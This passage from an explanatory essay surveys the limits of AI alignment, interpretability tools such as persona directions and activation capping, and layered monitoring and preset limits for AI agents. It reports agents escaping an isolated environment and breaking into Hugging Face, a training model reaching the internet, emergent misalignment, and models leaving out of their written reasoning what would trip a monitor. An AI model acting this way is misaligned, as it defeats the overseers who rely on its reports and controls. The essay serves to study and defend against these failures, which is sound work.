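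The proposed remedy, a population of competing agents, would face the same limits. If an agent's behaviour can't be predicted, nobody can guarantee that its rivals will restrain it. Competition might still reduce the rate of harm, but a proof of impossibility can't establish that it would.

### From impossible to merely impractical

Strictly speaking, undecidability does not apply to a language model with fixed weights and a limited context, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, that number is about 470,000 digits long. A computer could check every input in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice.

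Großmann therefore relies on a second group of results, about how much computation verification takes. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some systems and properties may be easy to check. He argues, reasonably, that the worst case still matters when someone wants a guarantee for every situation a system might meet.

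Narrow systems can offer such a guarantee. Suppose that a program controls refunds according to this table:

| Current state | Customer asks for a refund | Manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| No open request | Open a request | Do nothing |
| Open request | Do nothing | Pay and close the request |

Only one of the four entries leads to a payment, and it requires a manager's approval, so the program will never pay without approval, no matter how many messages arrive or in what order. This remains true if a language model handles the conversation with the customer, provided the model can't make payments itself. But checking the four entries can't show that the manager was right to approve, or that the language model gave the manager an honest summary.

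Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much more capable AI. Their 2024 proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a model of the world, a precise description of safe behaviour, and a verifier that checks one against the other. According to Großmann, this could give a quantitative guarantee, which would hold only if the description was right and the world model was accurate enough. He thinks that level of accuracy is very hard to achieve in an open environment.

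### Good intentions and mistaken beliefs

An agent that wants the right outcome can still do damage if it misjudges the world. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes "black swan" events inevitable in complex AI systems. By this they mean catastrophes that the system's model of the world treats as almost impossible or much less serious than they are.

Suppose an agent can finish a task by a safe route worth 8 points or a shortcut worth 10. The shortcut has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying data, which would lose 100,000 points, so it is worth 10 − 100 = −90 points on average. An agent that ignores the rare loss will value the shortcut at 10 and choose it, which leaves the user 98 points worse off on average than the safe route. But because the shortcut usually works, the agent may look slightly better than a careful one for months.

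Jin and Lee show that mistaken beliefs cannot cause such a gap when the environment has only two states or the task only one step. With at least three states and two steps, it is always possible to construct beliefs that lead to a disastrous plan. They conclude that disasters are inevitable in realistic settings.

That conclusion is too strong, because an agent could have such beliefs without every agent having them. An agent can also choose safely with imperfect beliefs. If the agent in the example thought the chance of data loss was one in 10,000, it would be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would value the shortcut at zero and still choose the safe route. Jin and Lee themselves note that bringing an agent's beliefs closer to reality can reduce the gap. Their argument is more convincing for dangers that nobody has thought of, because neither the agent nor its developers would know which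 belief to correct.

### Can aligned parts make a harmful whole?

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of AI systems is not automatically aligned even if each system has the right aims and accurate beliefs. A simple example supports this. Suppose two purchasing agents share an account containing $1,000, and each may spend up to $600 if the balance covers it. Both check the balance at the same moment, see $1,000 and each spend $600. Each has followed its instructions, but the account is now $200 overdrawn.

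Real examples can involve feedback. Großmann cites Ensign and colleagues' 2018 study of software that decides where to send police. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, so the software sends more officers there, and they record still more crime. This can happen even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate in the places officers visit.

Individually acceptable answers can also add up to something harmful. Hackers who can attack familiar systems may be unable to attack one built with unfamiliar software. An AI system could explain the software to them, interpret its logs and help adapt existing code without receiving any request that looks like part of an attack.

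The experimental evidence is less decisive. De Marzo and colleagues showed that conformity can keep a group stuck on the side its members would not have chosen individually. Großmann also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who studied models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. In that study, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

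A defender of alignment could reply that the parts in these examples had the wrong target. If the purchasing agents had been told to keep the shared account in credit, neither would have spent money without first reserving it. This reply works when developers can foresee the interaction and include it in the target, but not when they add each new kind of harm only after it has happened, because the target has to be fixed in advance.

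Developers can also align the group as a whole, for example by locking the account while one agent makes a purchase. Großmann responds that the problem then returns at the next level, when the group interacts with people, institutions and other groups. That is a good reason to doubt that aligning AI systems will make society safe. But the lock is enough for a bank that only wants to prevent overdrafts.

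### Must everyone agree on the target?

Großmann also questions whether there is any target to align with. People disagree about values, and their values change over time. AI systems may help change the values by which people judge them, for example if talking to them every day makes people more willing to let AI act independently.

Großmann discusses the work of Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who accept that people will continue to disagree. They propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process, which people could accept even when they disagree, as they can accept a law they voted against. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says it is then difficult to decide which process is fair.

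For many sudden failures, this disagreement hardly matters. If an agent deletes emails without approval after being told not to, its user doesn't need a theory of human values to know that it has done wrong. The target is more contested when a chatbot discusses politics or a recommender system influences what millions of people see. Even then, people can use a fair process to set a target in advance and test whether a system meets it, but the process can't ensure that people will still endorse the target later.

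### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

Many applications don't require perfect behaviour. If a service performs ten million tasks a day and fails once in a billion tasks, it will fail about once every 100 days. The average cost is $365 a year if each failure costs $100, but $36.5 billion a year if each costs $10 billion. Approximate alignment may therefore be enough for a service whose failures are rare and limited in cost, but a low failure rate does little to justify a service that could cause a catastrophe.

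Großmann agrees that many uses can tolerate some failures, but warns that failures may spread. If each failure causes *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) failures, including itself. The total is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and failures may keep multiplying until something else stops them. Making initial failures rarer does not lower *r*, so developers also have to stop failures from spreading.

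van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, ask what society should require of the risk that remains. They write about robots that continue to learn after people start using them, and compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so the designer makes the ground soft, limits the height of the equipment and removes sharp edges.

Existing rules already use the idea of residual risk, which is the risk left after a developer has taken precautions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, but does not fully specify how to judge this. van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions:

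- The risk must be limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether they could recover, and whether small harms could accumulate.
- Someone must be able to justify it publicly. A low average risk can still be unfair if it falls mainly on workers or vulnerable users who had no say in accepting it.
- People must be able to revise their judgement. A playground may become less safe, for instance, when hotter summers make metal equipment burn children.

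One recommendation is to introduce robots in stages. Developers first test what a robot can do, and experts decide which settings suit it. The robot then learns under supervision in an organisation such as a museum or hospital before anyone uses it at home. At each stage, people can change the plan or stop.

van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work, and these may find the conditions harder to meet. A robot's body limits where it can go and what it can reach, which helps people anticipate the harm it could do. An agent with internet access has much less obvious limits, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Staged introduction also works less well if an update can reach almost every user within two days, as the GPT-4o update did. Developers would have to repeat at least some of the stages for each important update.

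The conditions also cover more than the failure rate. An agent that deletes only one inbox in a million might still not meet them if its users had no backup and no warning of the risk.

### Existence, or rate and cost?

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control and accepts that narrow problems may be solvable. People who defend approximate alignment assume that some failures will remain. Few on either side would claim that training can rule out every sudden failure in a general-purpose system.

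Großmann and his critics disagree mainly about whether anyone can estimate and limit beforehand how often failures will happen and how much damage they will do. Großmann doubts it for systems that interact with a whole society, where small changes can cross thresholds that nobody knew about. His critics can point to particular uses where a developer knows what the system can reach and how much damage the worst outcome would do. Both may be right about the cases they have in mind, so evidence that an email assistant is safe enough would not settle the argument about millions of agents acting in an economy.

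The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wants development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. If that means proving that no general-purpose system will ever fail, they may never succeed, and Großmann worries that waiting for such a proof would delay other protections. If it means making the risk sufficiently low, someone has to specify how low, for which kinds of harm, and what evidence would show that a system had reached that level.

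## Can explainability give warning in time?

If training can't rule out sudden misbehaviour, people may still be able to prevent some of the harm by acting before it happens. Explainability could help by revealing a change inside a model before its behaviour changes. Such a warning can prevent the misbehaviour if it comes early enough and someone acts on it. Explainability can also show afterwards why a model misbehaved, which can guide a repair that makes a repeat less likely.

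In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 reported that the explainability company Goodfire had used Ai2's published training methods and data to study preference training, which shows a model examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the model's wider improvements. Developers can use such predictions to change the data before training starts, and tracing helps them repair a model afterwards. Outsiders can rarely predict or trace behaviour this way in commercial models, because few companies publish their training data.

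### Finding a character trait in a model's activations

Many methods treat a character trait as a direction in a model's activations. To find the direction for flattery, researchers ask the model the same questions under two contrasting instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid". They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. Because the questions are the same, the subject matter largely cancels out, leaving the difference in character.

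Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for candid ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The projection, which is the dot product of this direction with a new answer's activations, measures how flattering the answer is. For activations of (2.5, 4), the projection is 2.5, which is closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the candid average of 1. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for flattering and candid answers.

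In 2025, Anthropic's study *Persona Vectors* used directions of this kind for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which builds on that work, reports that the directions could detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. A developer can therefore compare a model's projections before and after an update and investigate any shift before releasing the new version. This might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but only if OpenAI had already chosen flattery as a trait to track.

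Developers can also use the projection to screen training data. If the answers in a new dataset project unusually far towards flattery, developers can inspect or remove them before training. *Persona Vectors* also proposed steering a model's activations during training to prevent unwanted changes.

### Does the internal signal come first?

The best evidence that an internal signal can precede visible misbehaviour comes from Wang and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. Their toxic persona feature was already more active in models trained on 5% bad data, even though those models still scored zero for misalignment. Models trained on larger shares of bad data did misbehave.

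However, the feature did not rise earlier in time, because Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each mixture of data. They did not show that a model trained on 5% bad data would later become misaligned. A developer who checked the training data because of the signal would have found a real problem, but that particular model might never have misbehaved.

The change in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's comparison, and measuring it took only one test prompt. This result is partly circular, because the team had chosen the feature for becoming more active in many of the same misaligned models. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which is better evidence because the team had not used that model to find the feature.

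Developers often don't know which kind of misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step of their search without any questions designed to reveal misalignment, comparing the models' activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most. Someone could read the text that activates each of those 100 features and notice that one responds to villains. But the team needed tests for a known problem to find out which features cause misbehaviour, and does not know how well that step would work without them.

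A developer would also have to watch several features. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning four open models on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

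Researchers usually find these features by examining a model that is already misaligned, so the features might only be a result of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts persona directions before anyone has trained a misaligned version, and uses random directions as a control. It argues that these directions are a cause of the misalignment and were present from the start. If so, developers could monitor them from the first step of fine-tuning.

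An early warning is most useful when the fault is easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o, but some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps. A model repaired with good health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. Developers would therefore need to retest for the original fault as well as the model's general behaviour.

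### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that shows how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona, regardless of what it has moved towards. Such a direction could serve as a more general alarm than a feature that tracks one kind of misbehaviour.

Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. The researchers discarded answers that were not sufficiently in character and averaged the activations for the rest.

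Next, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction had fantastical or theatrical characters at one end and characters such as reviewers and analysts at the other. The model's usual assistant persona was close to the reviewers' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

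Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by taking the average activations for ordinary assistant answers and subtracting the average for all the characters. This is the same subtraction as in the flattery example, except that it contrasts the assistant with every other character at once.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When the team told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it, but when they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma and Llama became mystical and theatrical when steered far enough.

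The team also tried the axis on base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not yet had alignment training. When steered towards the assistant, these models more often described themselves as having helpful human roles, such as therapist or consultant. Alignment training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from characters already present in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training ties the model only loosely to the assistant persona.

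### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues tested when three models leave the assistant persona by having other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation. Each tested model took part in 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with programming or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever AI played the user.

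A model tended to keep its usual persona when users asked for a specific task, a technical explanation or an edit. It drifted from that persona when they pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe what it experienced, requested a particular literary voice or shared painful feelings. Users can send any of these messages without meaning to attack the model, and a distressed user may be especially vulnerable to a bad reply.

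The content of a user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, a monitor might get little warning. But a message about grief usually follows other messages about painful feelings, so its content also carries information about the earlier conversation. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones, which may be one reason the result appears to differ from Johnson and Huo's finding that the earlier part of a conversation predicts more.

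Another experiment tested whether the axis could forecast harm. The team began each conversation by assigning the model a role and asking an unrelated question, measured where its reply fell on the axis, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Models whose first reply fell further from the assistant end of the axis gave harmful answers more often. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the first reply's position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

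The axis was more useful for identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones. Models that started close to the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, but those that started far away were often harmless. For example, models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, so an alarm based on distance alone would respond to both in the same way, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

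Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who helped people trade on inside information. After enough requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range. It had consistently complied with harmful requests before, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated attempts. This suggests that at least part of the drift came from the change in Qwen's input, not from a tipping point that would have kept it in the harmful role.

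### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues' method for holding a model near its usual persona is called activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum for the projection on the Assistant Axis. If *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum, the method replaces *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

Suppose the projection *h*·*v* is 0.5 and *τ* is 2. Then *h*·*v* − *τ* is −1.5, so the method adds 1.5*v* and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is already 3, the difference is positive, so the minimum of the difference and zero is zero, and *h* stays the same. With *v* = (1, 0), an activation of (0.5, 4) becomes (2, 4), and the part unrelated to the axis does not change.

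The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the projections recorded while the models acted as themselves or as other characters. This value was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the method probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly, as well as those that have drifted. It worked well only when they applied it to several layers at once (eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

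Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the three models studied to adopt a harmful character. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. At those rates, a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful.

The models' combined performance did not fall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests and harmful prompts, so the results may be somewhat better than a developer would get on new tests and prompts. None of the tests covers creative writing, in which a user may want the model to play a character.

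The method also helped in longer conversations. Llama drifted steadily while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to the signs of distress by encouraging the user to seek support from other people. The researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions so that they could compare the replies directly, but a real user might have responded differently to the better replies.

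### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Developers could also use the projection to alert a person when a model drifts too far. Lu and colleagues suggest measuring it in real time after release. But if such drift is rare, nearly all the alerts can be false even when the alarm classifies most conversations correctly.

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one out of 100,000 conversations, and an alarm detects 99% of these events and goes off by mistake in 0.1% of other conversations. In ten million conversations there will be 100 events, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also go off in about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 100 will signal a real event.

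In general, if *r* is the share of conversations with an event, *s* is the share of events the alarm detects, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*sr* / [*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)].

The table uses the same ten million conversations and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Real events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
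| 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more event. When events are rare, reducing false alarms does much more to increase the share of warnings that are correct. Developers can easily miss this if they test an alarm on a set of conversations where half are harmful, because about 99.9% of the original alarm's warnings would then be correct.

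A second check can help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms in the first row and dismisses 99% of the false ones, reviewers will see about 94 real events and 100 false alarms. False alarms also matter less when responding to them takes little effort. Activation capping makes a small correction automatically, so nobody has to review 10,000 conversations, though it may still spoil some harmless replies.

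OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's activations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sets the probes to catch as many possible risks as it can and accepts some false alarms. A second AI model reviews whatever the probes flag, and an investigative agent examines the remaining suspicious cases in more detail before people respond.

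OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes missed 20 events in a month, this sample would contain one of them on average. The sample is therefore unlikely to catch any single missed event, but over time it can be used to estimate how many events the probes miss.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex straight to the reviewing model, without using the probes first. This model reads the agent's reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context.

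OpenAI tested the system by replaying records from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The system did not forecast the escape, but it would have given people time to prevent the much more serious break-in.

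In a real incident in September, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging evidence about the whole system, but not about activation probes, which played no part if training runs already skipped them in September. The replay used an incident that OpenAI already understood, and catching it does not show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary work.

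AI reviewers can also make mistakes, as METR's investigators found when they used AI agents to study the Hugging Face incident. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that researchers lacked good ways to oversee groups of agents working together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An alarm that checks agents one at a time may miss a plan that is visible only across several of them.

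### What written reasoning can leave out

Reviewers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning because it is much easier to understand than activations. But the model generates this text like any other output, and it may omit some of what influenced the model's action. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to add a misleading hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the hint changes a model's answer in 100 cases, but the model mentions it in only 40. Someone who reads the reasoning would then miss the hint's influence in the other 60. The reasoning in those cases might still look sensible, because a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached for another reason.

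Written reasoning can still provide useful warnings. Wang and colleagues found that the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Versions trained to give bad advice were much more likely to mention another persona, such as "AntiGPT". They did this only some of the time, so the mentions could help to confirm a problem, but their absence would not rule one out.

These warnings may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. If a developer trains a model to stop setting off the monitor, the model may learn to leave out the words that caused the alarm while continuing to misbehave. One aim of OpenAI's monitoring is therefore to avoid giving models this incentive.

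Activation probes offer a partial check because they do not depend on what the model writes. But training could, in principle, also change the activations enough for a probe to miss the same behaviour. A developer who uses a probe as a training target will therefore need a separate one to check the result.

### Are the most useful abilities impossible to explain?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that explainability has a more basic limit. If people could fully explain a language model, they could write rules that predict its behaviour for every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of AI program popular in the 1980s that applies if-then rules based on human expertise. But language models can do much more than expert systems could, so Cheng concludes that their valuable abilities are exactly the ones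 that readable rules can't capture.

This argument compares language models with the expert systems that people wrote, not with every possible set of rules. Specialists in the 1980s could include only what they could put into words, so their failure does not rule out that researchers could extract a far larger and better set of rules from a trained model. It is more plausible that a complete set would be too long for anyone to understand.

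Cheng also cites a mathematical result that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must be wrong for some inputs. Those inputs may include the ones that cause a rare failure, so an explanation could be accurate in almost every conversation and still give no warning of that failure.

A warning can be useful without a complete explanation. The projection on the Assistant Axis explains very little about why Llama produced the words it did, but it fell as the conversation with the distressed user grew worse. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have value and recommends using them to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

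### Do the methods carry over to other models?

Developers can't simply copy a direction from one model to another, because the same position in two lists of activations may mean different things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models had almost the same direction. This comparison makes sense when the models share a set of activations, as fine-tuned versions of one original model do.

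Lu and colleagues compared the characters' positions along each direction in their three models. On the first direction, which closely resembles the Assistant Axis, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the third, the positions in Gemma were almost unrelated to those in the other two models. The method of finding the Assistant Axis therefore seems to work across models, but developers would need to calculate a separate axis and cap for each.

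They may also need to recalculate these after an update. Wang and colleagues note that they compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, when most internal features should still have the same meaning. Longer training could change the features themselves and require different tools.

The three models that Lu and colleagues studied were much smaller than leading commercial models, and none was a reasoning model or had its reasoning switched on. The assistant persona may also depend on patterns that no single direction can capture. OpenAI's use of activation probes shows that one leading developer considers the general approach practical, but it is not evidence that the Assistant Axis or the toxic persona feature would predict failures in its newest models.

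Outside researchers are beginning to examine these models. ITPro reports that Goodfire will study OpenAI's models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four outside assessments, promising only "deep access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) plans to investigate whether reasoning about undermining a model's alignment or controls would be detectable.

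If assessors already know which training runs went wrong, they can easily find an internal signal that rose beforehand. To test whether a signal gives useful warning, they would need to choose it and set the alarm level before they know which runs failed, then count the false alarms as well as the failures it catches.

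## How can limits fixed in advance bound what a system does?

A preset limit can reduce the damage from a fault even when nobody sees it coming, whereas an alarm helps only if it detects the fault. For example, if software outside a customer service agent caps total refunds at £1,000 a day, the agent cannot give away more than that, whether it has misread a summary, copied another agent's mistake or developed a fault that nobody has imagined.

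Suppose an agent goes wrong on one day in 1,000 and would give away £50,000 each time, an average loss of £50 a day. Training that halved the number of bad days would reduce this to £25. Capping the amount it can give away at £1,000 a day would reduce it to £1, without making bad days any rarer. But the cap would not stop the agent from insulting customers or revealing their addresses. People can set a limit without predicting why a system will fail, but they need to know which harm to measure.

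### Staying inside a safe set

Engineers who design controllers for vehicles and robots often express a limit as a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the system. The function is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For the refund agent, *h*(*x*) is £1,000 minus the refunds it has paid that day. For activation capping, *h*(*x*) is the projection on the Assistant Axis minus the minimum allowed.

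A plain cap rules out only the last step over the edge. Engineers can also limit each step on the way there, by requiring that

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now),

where *γ* is greater than 0 and no greater than 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which uses this rule to plan movements, explains that a smaller *γ* keeps the system further from the boundary. If *h*(now) is zero or more, so is (1 − *γ*) *h*(now), and *h*(next) is at least as large. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there as long as every action obeys the rule.

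For the refund agent, a *γ* of 0.5 means each refund can use at most half of what remains. The table shows what happens if the agent always pays the largest refund the rule allows.

| Refund | Left beforehand, *γ* = 0.5 | Largest refund, *γ* = 0.5 | Left beforehand, *γ* = 0.1 | Largest refund, *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1,000 | £500 | £1,000 | £100 |
| Second | £500 | £250 | £900 | £90 |
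| Third | £250 | £125 | £810 | £81 |
| Fourth | £125 | £62.50 | £729 | £72.90 |

The total approaches £1,000 but never passes it. When *γ* is 1, the rule becomes an ordinary cap, and a single mistaken refund can use the whole allowance.

The rule limits the cost of any one mistake, but an agent can make many mistakes quickly. Using up 90% of the allowance takes four refunds when *γ* is 0.5 and 22 when it is 0.1. If the software also allows only one refund a minute, staff have about three minutes to notice in the first case and about 21 in the second. But the lower value is harder on customers, because someone owed £300 could not get it in one payment, even at the start of the day.

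The refund agent can always satisfy its rule by paying nothing, but a moving car can reach a state where every option breaks its rule. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small car on a race track that travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and brakes at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Slowing from top speed to its minimum of 0.1 metres per second takes about 1.1 metres, but slowing from 0.5 metres per second takes only 12 centimetres. A fast car may therefore be unable to avoid leaving the track from a position that is safe for a slow one, so the safe set calculated in the paper shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises.

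If an AI agent is moving a company's records from one system to another, stopping it halfway may leave the records split between the two. Designers need a safe way to finish or undo the work from every point at which they might stop the agent.

Finding a good *h* is much harder than using one. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds, for each state, the actions that keep the system as far as possible from failure at its closest approach. If even those actions lead to failure, the state is unsafe. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the classical calculation has to cover a grid of states. With 100 values for each of the car's five quantities (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn), the grid has ten billion points. Other methods need less computation, but often produce a smaller safe set than necessary, which rules out some harmless actions.

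Limits on agents usually apply to a few quantities that ordinary software can count, such as money spent, messages sent or records deleted. These limits are easy to enforce, but they don't cover anything the software doesn't count, and a few numbers can't describe everything an agent with internet access might do.

### Simple controllers and shields

Wang, Cohen and colleagues divide a safety filter, their term for a device that enforces a safe set, into three parts. A monitor checks whether the main controller's next action would be safe. A fallback controller can keep the system within the safe set by itself. An intervention rule determines how the filter changes an action that fails the check.

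In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system, but the simple one takes over when the system nears the limit of the conditions from which the simple controller can still recover it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older, well-tested control laws of the 747. Safety depends only on the simple controller and the switch between the two, so nobody has to understand the complex controller completely.

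The switch also has to come early enough. If an agent can spend £100 a second and stopping it takes three seconds, the software must act while at least £300 remains.

Some filters leave the main controller alone until the system reaches the boundary, then replace its action entirely. This is the least restrictive approach in principle, but control may switch back and forth between the two if the main controller keeps steering towards the boundary. Other filters choose the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed, which gives a car a smoother ride. For an agent, the closest permitted action may make little sense. If an agent proposes a £700 refund and its limit is £500, the filter would pay £500, an amount nobody had decided on. Blocking the payment and passing the case to a person would probably be better.

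*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adapted the idea for systems that learn by trial and error. Researchers write rules about what must always or never happen, and software uses them to build a shield. The shield can offer the learner only safe actions, or replace an unsafe action the learner chooses. It uses only the learner's inputs and outputs, so it would still protect against unsafe actions after a sudden change inside the learner, provided that the rules and the shield's model of the surroundings were right.

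In most of the experiments, the shield also improved learning, probably because the learners wasted fewer attempts on actions that ended in disaster. So safety and performance don't always conflict, at least during training on well-defined tasks.

The main drawback is that the shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Building one is manageable when dangerous actions are easy to describe, such as driving into a wall, but harder for a coding agent, because the same command might delete a temporary file or a company's only copy of its accounts.

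### What these designs look like for AI agents

The software that carries out an agent's commands is a natural place for a limit, because it can block a command whatever led the model to issue it. Four kinds of limit are common.

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which data and tools the agent can reach | The agent misuses something it needs for its work |
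| Spending or rate cap | How much the agent does in total, or how fast | One action does great damage while counting for little |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Actions that nobody can undo | The reviewer approves a harmful request |
| Automatic halt | How long a fault continues | The damage comes before the halt, or the halt leaves work half done |

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that enforces several of these limits at once. Every model or tool call must go through it, including attempts to recover from errors. The gateway limits the agent's tokens, counts its tool calls, sets time limits for each request and for the whole task, and restricts the size of tool results. The limits beyond tokens matter because a tool can run up a large cost without using any tokens.

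Recovery work has a separate token reserve, so an agent that has used up its main budget can still clean up. The gateway also checks for anomalies using fixed rules instead of another AI model, so a misleading message can't manipulate it into dropping an alert.

*Bounded Autonomy* aims mainly to stop attackers from exhausting an agent's resources. For other kinds of damage, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares several controls and concludes that sandboxes (isolated environments with limited access to the rest of a system) contain harm well, especially from agents that run code. Rate limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do, but can't stop a single action with a large effect. Policy engines, which check each tool call against written rules, depend heavily on how precisely those rules describe the way tools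 interact.

The most detailed measurements concern spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026), an independent researcher, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents exceeded their budgets. Typically, an agent keeps retrying a failed step for a few cents each time, and the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public reports of software problems, so they show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

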